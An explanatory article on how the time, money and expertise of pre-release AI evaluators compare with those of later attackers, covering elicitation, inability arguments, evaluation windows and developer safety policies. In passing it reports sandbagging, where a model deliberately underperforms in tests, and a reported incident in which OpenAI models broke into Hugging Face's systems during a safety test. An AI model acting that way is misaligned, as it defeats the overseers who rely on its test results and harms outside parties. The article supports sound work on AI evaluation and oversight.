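# Resource asymmetry between pre-release evaluators and post-release attackers

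## What does it mean to say that attackers have more resources than evaluators?

Developers of large AI models test them before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They use the results to decide whether to release the model, add protections first or hold it back. This testing usually lasts days or weeks, with a fixed staff and budget. An attacker who gets hold of the model later may have months, and in a few cases specialist training or a state's money. Resource asymmetry is this difference in the time, money and expertise that the two sides can apply to the same model. It matters because a developer who reports that testers got no dangerous help from a model is, in effect, predicting what attackers will get from it.

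*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes three kinds of test in common use. In an automated assessment, the model answers questions or works through a computer task, and software scores the result. One well-known set has 322 questions on virology laboratory work. In expert red-teaming, specialists act as attackers and try to get harmful help from the model. An uplift study compares people with and without a model to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with other resources such as internet search. In a March 2026 trial by Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley, novices with several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity tasks as novices with only a search engine.

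Testing the harmful act would be dangerous, so testers choose proxy tasks where a model that fails the proxy should also fail at the real act. In cybersecurity, the usual proxy is a capture-the-flag exercise, where the model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden string of text.

How well a model does on a proxy task depends partly on the tester. Elicitation means getting a model to show its best performance on a task, through prompting, tools, added software, training or repeated attempts. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques such as giving the model a command line, picking the best of many answers, and building a scaffold, which is software that leads the model through a problem in steps and lets it revise its work. The institute cites research in which such techniques helped about as much as training the model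 with five to twenty times the computing power. A score therefore reflects both the model and the way it was tested, and Kaur (2026) states in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a different elicitation procedure or scoring rule changes the score without changing the model.

Testers also need a threat model, which describes who might cause harm with an AI model, what they want, what they have, and the steps they would take. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) build theirs from a threat actor, a route to harm and a target. In their worked example, a technical non-expert wants to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, and the testers must show that the AI model cannot raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. The choice of actor also determines how much elicitation is enough, since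 limited effort may do for an unskilled attacker but a sophisticated one calls for the best known methods.

### The premise behind "the model cannot do it"

An inability argument claims that a model is safe to release because it cannot do, or help a person do, something dangerous. *Safety Cases* (2024), an early account of how developers might justify releasing advanced systems, gives the example of a diamond that is safe even with no lock on the door, because the robber is an infant who cannot walk yet. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) observes that developers were relying mainly on such arguments.

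*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expected them to lose that role as models crossed capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards or no release. There are already signs of this. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction, and that it warned that ruling out the next threshold might soon become difficult or impossible.

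*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) sets out the four steps that the argument follows in practice. Testers list the ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks for them, try to get the model to do the tasks, and trigger some response, such as holding back the release, if it succeeds. If it does not succeed, the developer concludes that the model probably lacks the ability. That conclusion assumes, often without the developer saying so, that the testers tried at least as hard and as skilfully as any later attacker will. Otherwise the model may have the ability, and the testers may simply have failed to draw it out.

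*Safety Cases* states the premise explicitly, saying that testers must be "sufficiently competitive" with users at finding ways to cause harm. Defending this premise means working out who the attackers might be, what resources they are likely to have and how badly they want a catastrophe. Microsoft's safety policy comes close to stating it, saying that the company should extrapolate its elicitation resources to those of the actors in its threat models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored this policy at 75 per cent for showing that its elicitation matches that of attackers, and called for more detail on the resources Microsoft assumes those attackers have.

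Whether the premise is believable depends on the attacker. In a second paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) think testers can probably outperform amateurs. They doubt that testers can match a state, and they note that a state's real abilities are classified, so a developer would struggle even to know what it had to match. But they worry less about this because a state with its own experts may find it easier to pursue its aims directly than to spend heavily on elicitation. That seems right for a model that does roughly what those experts can already do, but not for one that offers them something new or automates attacks on a scale they could not staff.

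### What counts as a resource

"More resources" sounds like a comparison of two budgets. Elicitation draws on several things, though, and money does not buy all of them.

With more calendar time, attackers can fail, redesign and try again, and they can use techniques that nobody had invented when the evaluators did their work. More people can work in parallel, and attackers also benefit from the work of ordinary users, who publish better prompts and scaffolds for their own harmless purposes. (*Safety Cases* concedes that a test team will probably not find the best scaffold for a given task.) Money and computing power allow repeated attempts and fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples.

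The AI Security Institute treats domain expertise and skill with AI as separate ways in which malicious actors differ. A virologist can tell a sound protocol from a merely plausible one but may be poor at getting a model to write it. A machine-learning engineer may be able to get a protocol from the model but not know whether it is sound.

The last dimension, information and access, covers what someone knows about the model, which version they can use, and whether they can see or change its internals. Testers may have an advantage here, because a developer can give them a helpful-only model, trained to follow instructions without refusing, and let them fine-tune it, while the public gets only a monitored service. But an attacker may have better information of another kind. Goemans and colleagues mention a state whose private database of software vulnerabilities would make better training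 material than anything the testers own.

Evaluators also differ in their resources. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, find that outside evaluators often have limited access, information and time, and treat these as separate shortages. An outside team that can only query the model may know less about it than the developer's own staff and have less time to study it. So neither attackers nor evaluators necessarily have more of every resource.

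### The problem in symbols

Let r be a list of someone's resources, with one entry for each dimension: time, people, money and computing power, domain expertise, skill with AI, information and access. Let C(r) be the best performance that someone with resources r can reach with the model on a given task, and let T be the capability threshold. The evaluators have r_E and the attacker has r_A. At best, a test yields C(r_E). The inability argument needs something else:

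C(r_A) < T

It is fairly safe to assume that extra resources do not lower the best performance their owner can achieve, because the owner can leave them unused. What this implies about attackers and evaluators depends on how their resources compare.

- If the evaluators have at least as much of everything, then C(r_A) ≤ C(r_E). A result below T carries over to the attacker, and the inability argument works. This is the hidden premise in its strongest form.
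- If the attacker has at least as much of everything, then C(r_E) ≤ C(r_A). The test gives only a lower bound on what the attacker can reach. A result above T shows danger; a result below T leaves the matter open.
- If each side leads on something, neither inequality follows. Without further argument the test bounds the attacker's performance in neither direction.

Suppose the threshold is 50 per cent of the tasks in a hacking suite. The evaluators have three weeks and may fine-tune the model, and they reach 40 per cent. An attacker who has thirty weeks, may also fine-tune, and is otherwise equally capable can reach at least 40 per cent. The true figure could be 45 or 65, and nobody can tell which from the test. If the attacker cannot fine-tune, thirty weeks of work on prompts and tools might still lead to 65 per cent, or the attacker might get stuck at 30. Choosing between those figures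 would require measuring how much the extra weeks and fine-tuning each add to the score.

The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance testers got from a model and the performance someone else could get from it, and it can be large. Barnett and Thiergart cite OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5 per cent of buffer overflows, a type of software flaw, in one benchmark's original tests. With a new scaffold from another project, the same model exploited 71 per cent on the first attempt and all of them when it could retry.

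The inability argument is harder to make in practice than in symbols. C(r_E) is the best score the evaluators could have reached, and a real team may fall short of it because of a software bug or poorly chosen prompts. Its score is then not a guaranteed ceiling on what attackers can reach, even if the team has more resources than they do. The inequality also has to hold for every attacker in the threat model for as long as people can use the model, and r_A will grow during that time. Finally, T applies to the dangerous task, but the score comes from a proxy. If an attacker can cause the same harm by a route the proxy does not cover, even matching the attacker's resources exactly will not help.

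Uplift does not necessarily rise with resources. Let B(r) be what someone achieves without the model, so that uplift is C(r) − B(r). An expert team will usually have a higher C than a novice but also a much higher B, so its uplift may well be smaller. A developer whose threshold refers to uplift therefore cannot assume that the strongest testers it can find will show the maximum uplift.

A lower bound is still evidence, but its strength depends on the testers. For Kaur, it depends on the gap between two probabilities: q1, the chance that the procedure finds harm if the model is dangerous, and q0, the chance that it does so if the model is acceptable. Finding nothing multiplies the odds of danger by (1 − q1)/(1 − q0). Suppose "dangerous" means that the attacker could get past T, and the odds start even. With q1 at 0.9 and q0 at 0.1, one clean result lowers the probability of danger to 10 per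 cent. If the evaluators are so much weaker than the attacker that q1 is only 0.2, and q0 is unchanged, the same result lowers it only to 47 per cent, which hardly justifies running the test.

Extra effort may not reveal a model's full ability if the model sandbags, or deliberately underperforms in a test. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that behavioural tests give no upper bound on ability unless the model cooperates, and that pressing a concealing model harder does not change this, although changing the evaluator can. Goemans and colleagues consider sandbagging less relevant where the only concern is human misuse. A model that hides an ability from testers might also hide it from an attacker, but this is not guaranteed.

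### Ability and safeguards

All of this concerns what a model can do, which is a separate question from how long its safeguards hold. Discussions of AI testing often confuse the two, partly because people use "red-teaming" for both. Safeguards include training a model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring accounts. Goemans and colleagues define inability as holding "even absent any safeguards". A control argument, by contrast, says that the model cannot cause the harm given the safeguards in place, as if the robber in the diamond example were a capable adult but in jail.

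A capability test should use a helpful-only model where one exists, so that refusals are not mistaken for lack of ability. Charnock and colleagues warn that the protections on a released model can hide how much it can do. A safeguard test keeps the protections on and measures how much work it takes to get past them. It gives little evidence of whether the advice behind the protections would work, even if the tester breaks them in ten minutes, and none if the tester never breaks them.

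More time and skill help an attacker on both fronts, but the developer of a hosted model can still respond after release. If someone gets round the model's filters, the developer can repair them, block the account or withdraw the model. A developer whose inability argument has failed may therefore still have a control argument, provided nobody steals the model's parameters. The developer has none of these responses for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. As Zhang notes, attackers can switch off its external filters and fine-tune away its refusals without the developer seeing. If the developer's case for releasing such a model is that it gives attackers no dangerous help, the case depends on C(r_A), which the developer has to estimate before release.

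## How much time, staff and money do evaluators get before a release?

The evaluators in the example above had three weeks with the model. Outside evaluators, who test a model without working for its developer, often get less. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, is a public list of their evaluation windows, drawn from evaluators' reports and from system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and its tests. An AI model did the research for the list, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it, so individual figures may still be wrong. Other sources support two of the figures. A copy of the evaluator's own page on GPT-4.5, kept by Longterm Wiki, also puts access at a week before release, and Charnock and colleagues give the same short window for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

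Several evaluators appear more than once in the list. METR is a nonprofit that measures, among other things, how long a task a model can complete on its own. SecureBio tests for biological risks, and Apollo Research tests whether models secretly work against their developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a US government body.

| Date | Model | Outside evaluator | Disclosed time | What the figure counts |
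|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Unnamed groups | "A number of weeks" | Access, queries only |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | OpenAI's recruited red-teamers | About 2.5 months | Inferred from the start of red-teaming and the launch date |
| Sep 2024 | o1-preview | METR | 6 days | Access until testing ended (12 days for the smaller o1-mini) |
| Feb 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | METR | About 1 week | Most of the work |
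| Feb 2025 | GPT-4.5 | METR | 7 days | Access to an earlier version |
| Apr 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | METR | 15 days or 3 weeks | Work (OpenAI and METR give different figures) |
| Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | METR | 3 weeks | Work; access began 4 weeks before release |
| Sep 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Under 1 week | Evaluation time |
| Nov 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | 2 weeks | Work |
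| Nov 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | Testing (CAISI had one week) |
| Feb 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | Testing (CAISI had one week) |
| Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 8 days | Testing of two versions |
| Jun 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | No figure | METR's list of what OpenAI provided |
| Sep 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | METR | No figure | METR's notice of its evaluation |

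Nine of these releases fall between February 2025 and April 2026, and the testing window was eight days or less for six of them. The evidence is mixed on whether windows are shrinking. METR's time with OpenAI's main models grew from a week in February 2025 to three weeks that August, while the UK institute's time with Anthropic's fell from eight days in November 2025 to three working days in February 2026. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), some testers complained that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks.

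The table is not a representative sample of the industry, because many developers had outsiders test a model and never published how long the testers had. Those windows could be longer or shorter than the ones listed. The rows also measure different things, and testers may not have worked for the whole time they had access. CAISI had Opus 4.5 for a week and spent at least two or three days red-teaming it, but how it spent the rest of the week is not public. METR received GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, six days before the release. GPT-4o's two and a half months cover a whole programme of red-teaming, and OpenAI did not state how long any one tester had.

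For the later releases of 2026, evaluators have given more detail about what they could access than about how long they had access. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) lists the final version, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual guardrails), the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering), a set-up guide for OpenAI's coding software, and answers to a questionnaire about risk. The list does not include the length of access. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post before publication. The notice for Claude Opus 5.5 in METR's *Updates*, dated 22 September, also omits the length of access.

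### What a short window rules out

Charnock and colleagues say that in one to three weeks, evaluators can run public benchmarks and try prompts they already have, which is enough to find obvious problems. Evaluators usually cannot design a new test, build a scaffold suited to the model, or repeat runs that failed for technical reasons. Such work raises scores, as a new scaffold did for GPT-4 Turbo.

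Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected that the experiments it needed would take significant time to develop. Anthropic sent it a first version on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later, and released the model on 5 February. Apollo has indicated that it had less testing time than those dates suggest. Apollo tests for misaligned behaviour, not misuse, but a misuse tester with too few days faces the same choice between a rushed test and no assessment. Declining was arguably more informative than a rushed test that found no problems, which would have been weak evidence but might still have reassured readers of the system card.

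The best-known figure for adequate evaluation time is in the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with EU law. An appendix describes at least 20 business days, or four working weeks, as "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". Under the code, developers should also match the elicitation that misusers could realistically manage. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, gives the same 20-day figure for "substantially novel systems". The UK institute had three working days with Opus 4.6, which is 15 per cent of the 20 days. An eight-day window contains at most six working days, or 30 per cent. Among the recent models, GPT-5 came closest. METR had it for exactly 20 business days if access lasted until the day of release, which is unclear, but METR worked on the evaluation for only three weeks.

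Charnock and colleagues build the figure into three proposed levels of outside access, which they match to the code's own grades of "appropriate" practice.

- **Access Level 1** lets evaluators query the model, including a helpful-only version, read its chain of thought and switch its filters off. They get basic information about its training and safeguards, and at least 20 business days.
- **Access Level 2** adds fine-tuning, the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, and a detailed account of the developer's own tests. The minimum time is the same.
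- **Access Level 3** opens up the model's internal workings and the developer's full test reports, and allows more than 20 business days, since these methods are slower and there is more to read.

Level 1 is meant for minor updates and low-risk models, yet most rows in the table show less time than it specifies. Charnock and colleagues think developers could meet Level 2 today. They also conclude that one kind of access can only partly replace another. Seeing the model's word probabilities lets a tester reach a statistically sound result from fewer samples, which saves some time. But an evaluator with only a week cannot read and use a large file of internal documents, so providing more information without more time may achieve little.

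Longer windows require developers to assign staff to support the evaluators, may delay a release, and leave more people holding secrets that could leak. The model may also change so much in four weeks that the evaluators test a version quite different from the one the public gets.

That last problem already exists with short windows. Developers keep training and adjusting a model until shortly before release, and they give evaluators a checkpoint, which is a version saved during that process. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and the UK institute tested an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5. SecureBio had eight days to test two checkpoints of GPT-5.5. Testers who receive a new checkpoint halfway through must either start again or hope that the old results still hold, and developers don't tell the public how much the final model differs from the versions tested.

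### What tests cost

Testers often cannot make up for a lack of time by running many attempts at once. Researchers told Axios that they frequently share a single connection to the model with other testers, quickly reach its query limit, and cannot finish large evaluations before the release. Repeated attempts and long agent runs, in which a model uses tools to work through a task over many steps, are central to elicitation and use up the query limit fastest.

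Agent runs are also expensive, and more so as models improve, because testers need longer tasks to find out where a better model fails. Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, estimated the relationship from published test data. Doubling the time a human would need for a task roughly doubled the cost of having a model attempt it. Suppose testers want tasks of every length from b hours to u hours, with the same number of tasks in each doubling of length. The total cost is then proportional to u − b, since the longest doubling costs about as much as all the shorter ones together. Testers who can afford only a fraction f of this, and who drop the longest tasks first, are left with a longest task of

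b + f(u − b)

If the full budget covers tasks that would take a person 1 to 64 hours, half the budget covers tasks of up to 32.5 hours. A tenth of the budget covers tasks of up to 7.3 hours, so the testers get no direct evidence about work that would take a person several days.

Bova simulated how such cuts affect the detection of a dangerous ability, setting the capability threshold at tasks that take roughly two weeks. The result depended on how the testers scored the model. With a weighted average of success rates, which Bova takes to resemble usual practice, testers on a reduced budget noticed later that a model had crossed the threshold, and in many runs they never noticed. With METR's method, which fits a curve to success rates at different task lengths and estimates the model's ability from it, even large cuts caused no delay. Good statistics can therefore make up for some of the missing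 money, but this assumes that the curve keeps its shape beyond the tasks that testers ran, and Bova held its slope fixed for simplicity. The simulation also leaves out how research time affects elicitation, which Bova lists as future work.

Hard cybersecurity tests can be expensive to build. Many models now score so highly on routine hacking exercises that the exercises no longer distinguish between them. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a "hard mode" version of a popular benchmark, in which models must find and exploit serious unpublished flaws, known as zero-days. To build it responsibly, Canal's team would have to buy information about these flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments bid up prices. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran a model. One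 developer replied that its model could search the open internet for new flaws instead, which would avoid that expense but would mean attacking software that other people are using.

An uplift study with human participants fits even less well into a week, since the researchers have to recruit people first.

### Who does the testing

Evaluators rarely publish staff numbers. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring its AI agents, and that autumn two people, from METR and the research group Redwood Research, spent three weeks on OpenAI's. Both exercises revealed several new weaknesses, so small teams can be productive. Microsoft had more than 70 experts work on GPT-5 over several weeks, but it is also OpenAI's largest investor, so it is a poor example of an outside evaluator.

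Lack of funds explains only part of this. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. That money can pay for staff and computing power, but not for earlier access to an unreleased model. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that evaluators get short windows and limited connections because access is voluntary and "you have to stay on their good side". An evaluator who demands four weeks could be refused access altogether.

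Developers' own teams do not have to wait for the company to send them a checkpoint, so they can start testing during training and continue after the release. Apollo Research concedes that developers have substantially more context on their own training runs than outsiders could feasibly gain. The table omits this internal work, so it understates the total effort that goes into testing a model. An inability argument can draw on the best result that either internal or external evaluators obtained.

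Outside evaluators are still useful alongside a developer's internal work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says they bring independence and fresh methods, and may help most in specialised or classified areas where a developer lacks the data or expertise. If the attacker in the threat model is a state, the people who know most about such attackers probably work for a government. The government testers in the table had between three working days and about a week.

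### Evaluators inside the company

Two large developers changed their arrangements in autumn 2026, after OpenAI's models, during a safety test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a final checkpoint could have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. It proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with an employee's access.

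Anthropic committed to this in September. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team now has "employee-like access", and the company hopes to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members use company equipment and internal tools on Anthropic's premises.

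OpenAI followed in November with four groups: METR, Apollo, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). That is around 500 working days, compared with 15 for one person over three weeks. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards), and will set its own priorities and design its own elicitation experiments within it. Transluce has six weeks from early December. It takes no fee, but its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that OpenAI will pay for the computing power.

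These arrangements loosen several of the limits above. Evaluators can look at checkpoints from training without waiting for a nearly finished model. Their work does not have to end a few days before a launch, and some no longer pay for their own runs. METR had already begun to move in this direction with its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assesses companies instead of single models, on a schedule that does not depend on releases.

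Developers still decide how much access evaluators get. Transluce can ask OpenAI for more, but OpenAI can refuse, and Transluce itself does not call its access "employee-like". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme and its choice of partners but argues that it falls well short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

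Deeper access does not always let evaluators publish more. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed a single internal document under the old terms, which allowed Anthropic to veto the whole review, but Anthropic redacted nothing. A few weeks later, a METR team with far deeper access assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The team could share its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the team found most informative because, it said, that evidence could help other AI developers. The public gets a better-informed judgement than before but has to take more of it on trust. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that this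 trust is misplaced, because METR has too few staff and close social ties to the company, and because Anthropic can withdraw the access whenever it likes.

What the embedded teams study matters more for the problem of attackers than any of this. OpenAI's first assessments cover the alignment of its models and the safeguards around them during training and internal use. Apollo will examine whether a model might subvert its developers' control, and Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's tests catch deception. None of the four teams has the task of measuring how much a released model could help a determined person with a weapon or a cyberattack. Anthropic lists SecureBio among its evaluators, but its announcement of employee-like access concerns METR. The extra months have so far gone mainly to misalignment research, and there is little sign yet that outside testers of misuse have gained the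 same extra time.

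## How strong an attacker do safety policies and laws assume?

Whether a week of misuse testing is enough depends on which attackers the testers are meant to simulate. Developers that specify these attackers do so in a frontier safety policy, a published set of rules on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. Zhang collected every description of an attacker from the policies that twelve developers had published by April 2026. Four of the twelve (Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia and xAI) described no attacker for either weapons or cyberattacks. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly published no such descriptions, although they have the least control over a model after its release.

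Several of the other policies distinguish two kinds of attacker. The first has little training and wants to make a known weapon. The worry is how many such people there are. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) said that a model that helped them could "greatly increase the number of actors" able to do such damage. The second is an expert, or a well-funded team with experts, that wants to make a new one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers both. A model reaches its High threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives meaningful help to "novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background. It reaches the Critical threshold if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

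The table below compares seven developers. Anthropic's row follows its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, and OpenAI's follows the framework just described. The other rows give the wording that Zhang recorded in April.

| Developer | Policy date | Attacker for chemical and biological weapons | Attacker for cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Feb 2025 | "a non-subject matter expert" | "moderately skilled", such as someone with undergraduate-level understanding |
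| Anthropic | Jul 2026 | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree; for novel weapons, a "well-resourced team" | No cyber threshold |
| Google DeepMind | Sep 2025 | "low to medium resourced actors" | "well-resourced state actors" |
| Magic | Jul 2024 | A malicious non-expert or an expert | Talented computer science undergraduate with 3 months and $1 million of computing power |
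| Meta | Apr 2026 | From small cells of low or moderate skill to "a group with extensive resources" | No attacker; the yardstick is work that takes expert teams a month or more |
| Microsoft | Feb 2025 | "medium-skilled" (for example, a STEM education) or expert (PhD level) | From "low-skilled" to "a well-resourced and expert actor" |
| OpenAI | Apr 2025 | Novices; experts for new threats | Thresholds describe what the model can do |

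Zhang also lists "terrorists" and "professional hackers" for OpenAI, but those words come from an appendix of sample safeguards, not from the thresholds.

Most of these descriptions are about education, which doesn't determine how much time an attacker has, how many people they work with, or whether they can fine-tune a model. Of the policies Zhang surveyed, only the one from Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, specifies how long the attacker has. (Meta's month is how long human experts would need.) Leaving out the attacker's time is a serious omission, because calendar time is one of the clearest advantages an attacker has over a tester.

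Magic describes its attacker unusually precisely. Its test is whether someone at the level of a talented undergraduate, spending three months and $1 million on computing power, would have a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure. Three months is about 65 working days, more than twenty times as long as the UK institute had with Claude Opus 4.6. Magic doesn't specify, for example, how large a chance counts as substantial or whether the attacker can fine-tune the model. But testers could plan an experiment around this description, or at least work out how far their own effort fell short of it.

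OpenAI's cyber thresholds hardly depend on the attacker's skill. A model is Critical if, with suitable tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human intervention. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 1 September 2026) placed Astra at this level, the first OpenAI model to reach it. An unskilled attacker could be dangerous with such a model, but would still need access to it, the right tools and enough money for repeated attempts. The wording of the thresholds may soon change, as *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version of OpenAI's framework was under way.

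Some policies are more exact about what the attacker could do without the model. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. In the notation used earlier, uplift is C(r) − B(r). These policies specify the tools that B assumes, but mostly don't specify r, the attacker's resources. Without a fixed date for those tools, each new model could look harmless because last year's model already gave similar help.

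### How Anthropic's stronger attacker changed

Anthropic has described the stronger attacker in its policy in three ways since March 2025, and the changes show how little information a label gives. Version 2.2 had a threshold for models that would substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" develop weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect in April, referred instead to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", the wording in Zhang's survey. Anthropic revised the threshold again on 26 May, and the current version refers to a "well-resourced team". A model reaches the threshold if it lets such a team do what would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists.

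A footnote's example of a well-resourced team is a programme with millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs from top international universities. The assumed attacker may well have become weaker, even though its label changed from "moderately" to "well" resourced, because a state weapons programme of moderate size could easily have more than a few million dollars. Nobody outside the company could have noticed this without the footnote.

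Developers can be more precise about attackers who might steal a model. Google DeepMind's policy refers to a grading of hacking groups by RAND, a research institute. The security standard in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy covered attackers including activist hackers, organised criminals, terrorist organisations and corporate spies. It excluded states that specifically targeted the company and roughly ten non-state groups with state-level resources. Anthropic excluded them because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not make them meaningfully more dangerous. The standard therefore relied on an inability argument about the attackers whom testers are least able to match.

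### Promises to match the attacker

A policy's assumption about the attacker affects a test only if the testers try about as hard as that attacker would. One element listed in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* is an intention to test models without underestimating their full capabilities. Some developers go further and set their testing effort according to the attacker they assume.

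Microsoft's commitment, mentioned earlier, is the most direct. It promises to extrapolate from its own elicitation resources to those of attackers. This makes the promise more feasible, because testers can make a smaller effort and estimate what a larger one would achieve. But they still need to know how far to extrapolate, and the phrase "a well-resourced and expert actor" doesn't include a figure.

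Meta promises to model "competent, incentivized adversaries" and to account for their money, computing power, restricted materials and laboratory facilities. This list is broader than most and includes physical resources that testers at a software company may find hard to reproduce.

OpenAI wants its tests to approximate "the high end of expected elicitation" by people trying to misuse the model. Its testers use the most capable settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolds. They should also adapt their methods to the access attackers will have, for example by fine-tuning the model if OpenAI plans to release its parameters. These requirements cover technique but don't set a number of hours, testers or dollars. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique, points out that the framework does not discuss the details of its capability evaluations.

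OpenAI also concedes that any one-time elicitation gives "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", on what may emerge in real use, because scaffolds and other techniques keep improving. It promises to watch for such progress and reassess its tests when needed. This addresses attackers who benefit from later inventions, but does less about those who use today's techniques for longer, or with more money, than the testers did.

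Anthropic has moved furthest from a fixed rule. Its first policy, in 2023, set numerical requirements, such as using 1 per cent of compute for elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold. In October 2024 the company replaced these with a general requirement to match the expected efforts of potential adversaries and to estimate informally how further progress would change the results. It said that specific methods can go out of date and that the science could not yet support an exact buffer.

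Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required researchers to show that they could not get sufficiently useful results from the model even with "enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers". They had to assume that someone might steal the model or get past its safeguards, so they tested versions without safety training. They also had to consider what an attacker could gain from scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting. The policy aimed to cover techniques available to a "moderately resourced group", meaning techniques that needed neither confidential information nor large amounts of custom infrastructure. Anthropic included some headroom for improvements in the months after the test, though it admitted that these were very hard to estimate.

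The complete rewrite of February 2026 removed this rule. In version 3.4, Anthropic promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk and to publish a Risk Report with its evidence and reasoning every three to six months, but it no longer promises to match attackers' elicitation. The company prefers to set out what sort of argument a developer should make and which actors that argument should address. A Risk Report could still compare the testers' effort with an attacker's, and Anthropic's staff may continue to make that comparison internally. But if a report omits the comparison, outsiders can no longer cite a rule that required it.

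In its current policy, Anthropic plans to improve its internal red-teaming until it finds jailbreaks, or ways around the safeguards, better than all the outside participants in its bug bounty programmes combined. Comparing what the two groups find could show whether it has met this goal. The goal applies only to safeguards, and Anthropic has set no equivalent for its tests of what a model can do.

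One advantage of the old numerical rules was that people could see when Anthropic broke them. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) lists several shortcomings from the first year. Tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several answers or having the model reason step by step. Anthropic judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low and said it had begun to track such gaps. But a promise to match attackers is weak evidence that testers did so, since even a well-resourced developer left out techniques that an amateur could try in an afternoon.

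### What the law requires

The European Union's code of practice comes closest to a legal duty to match attackers. Developers who sign it should elicit a model's capabilities as well as misusers realistically could. The usefulness of this duty depends on which misusers the developers themselves describe in their threat models.

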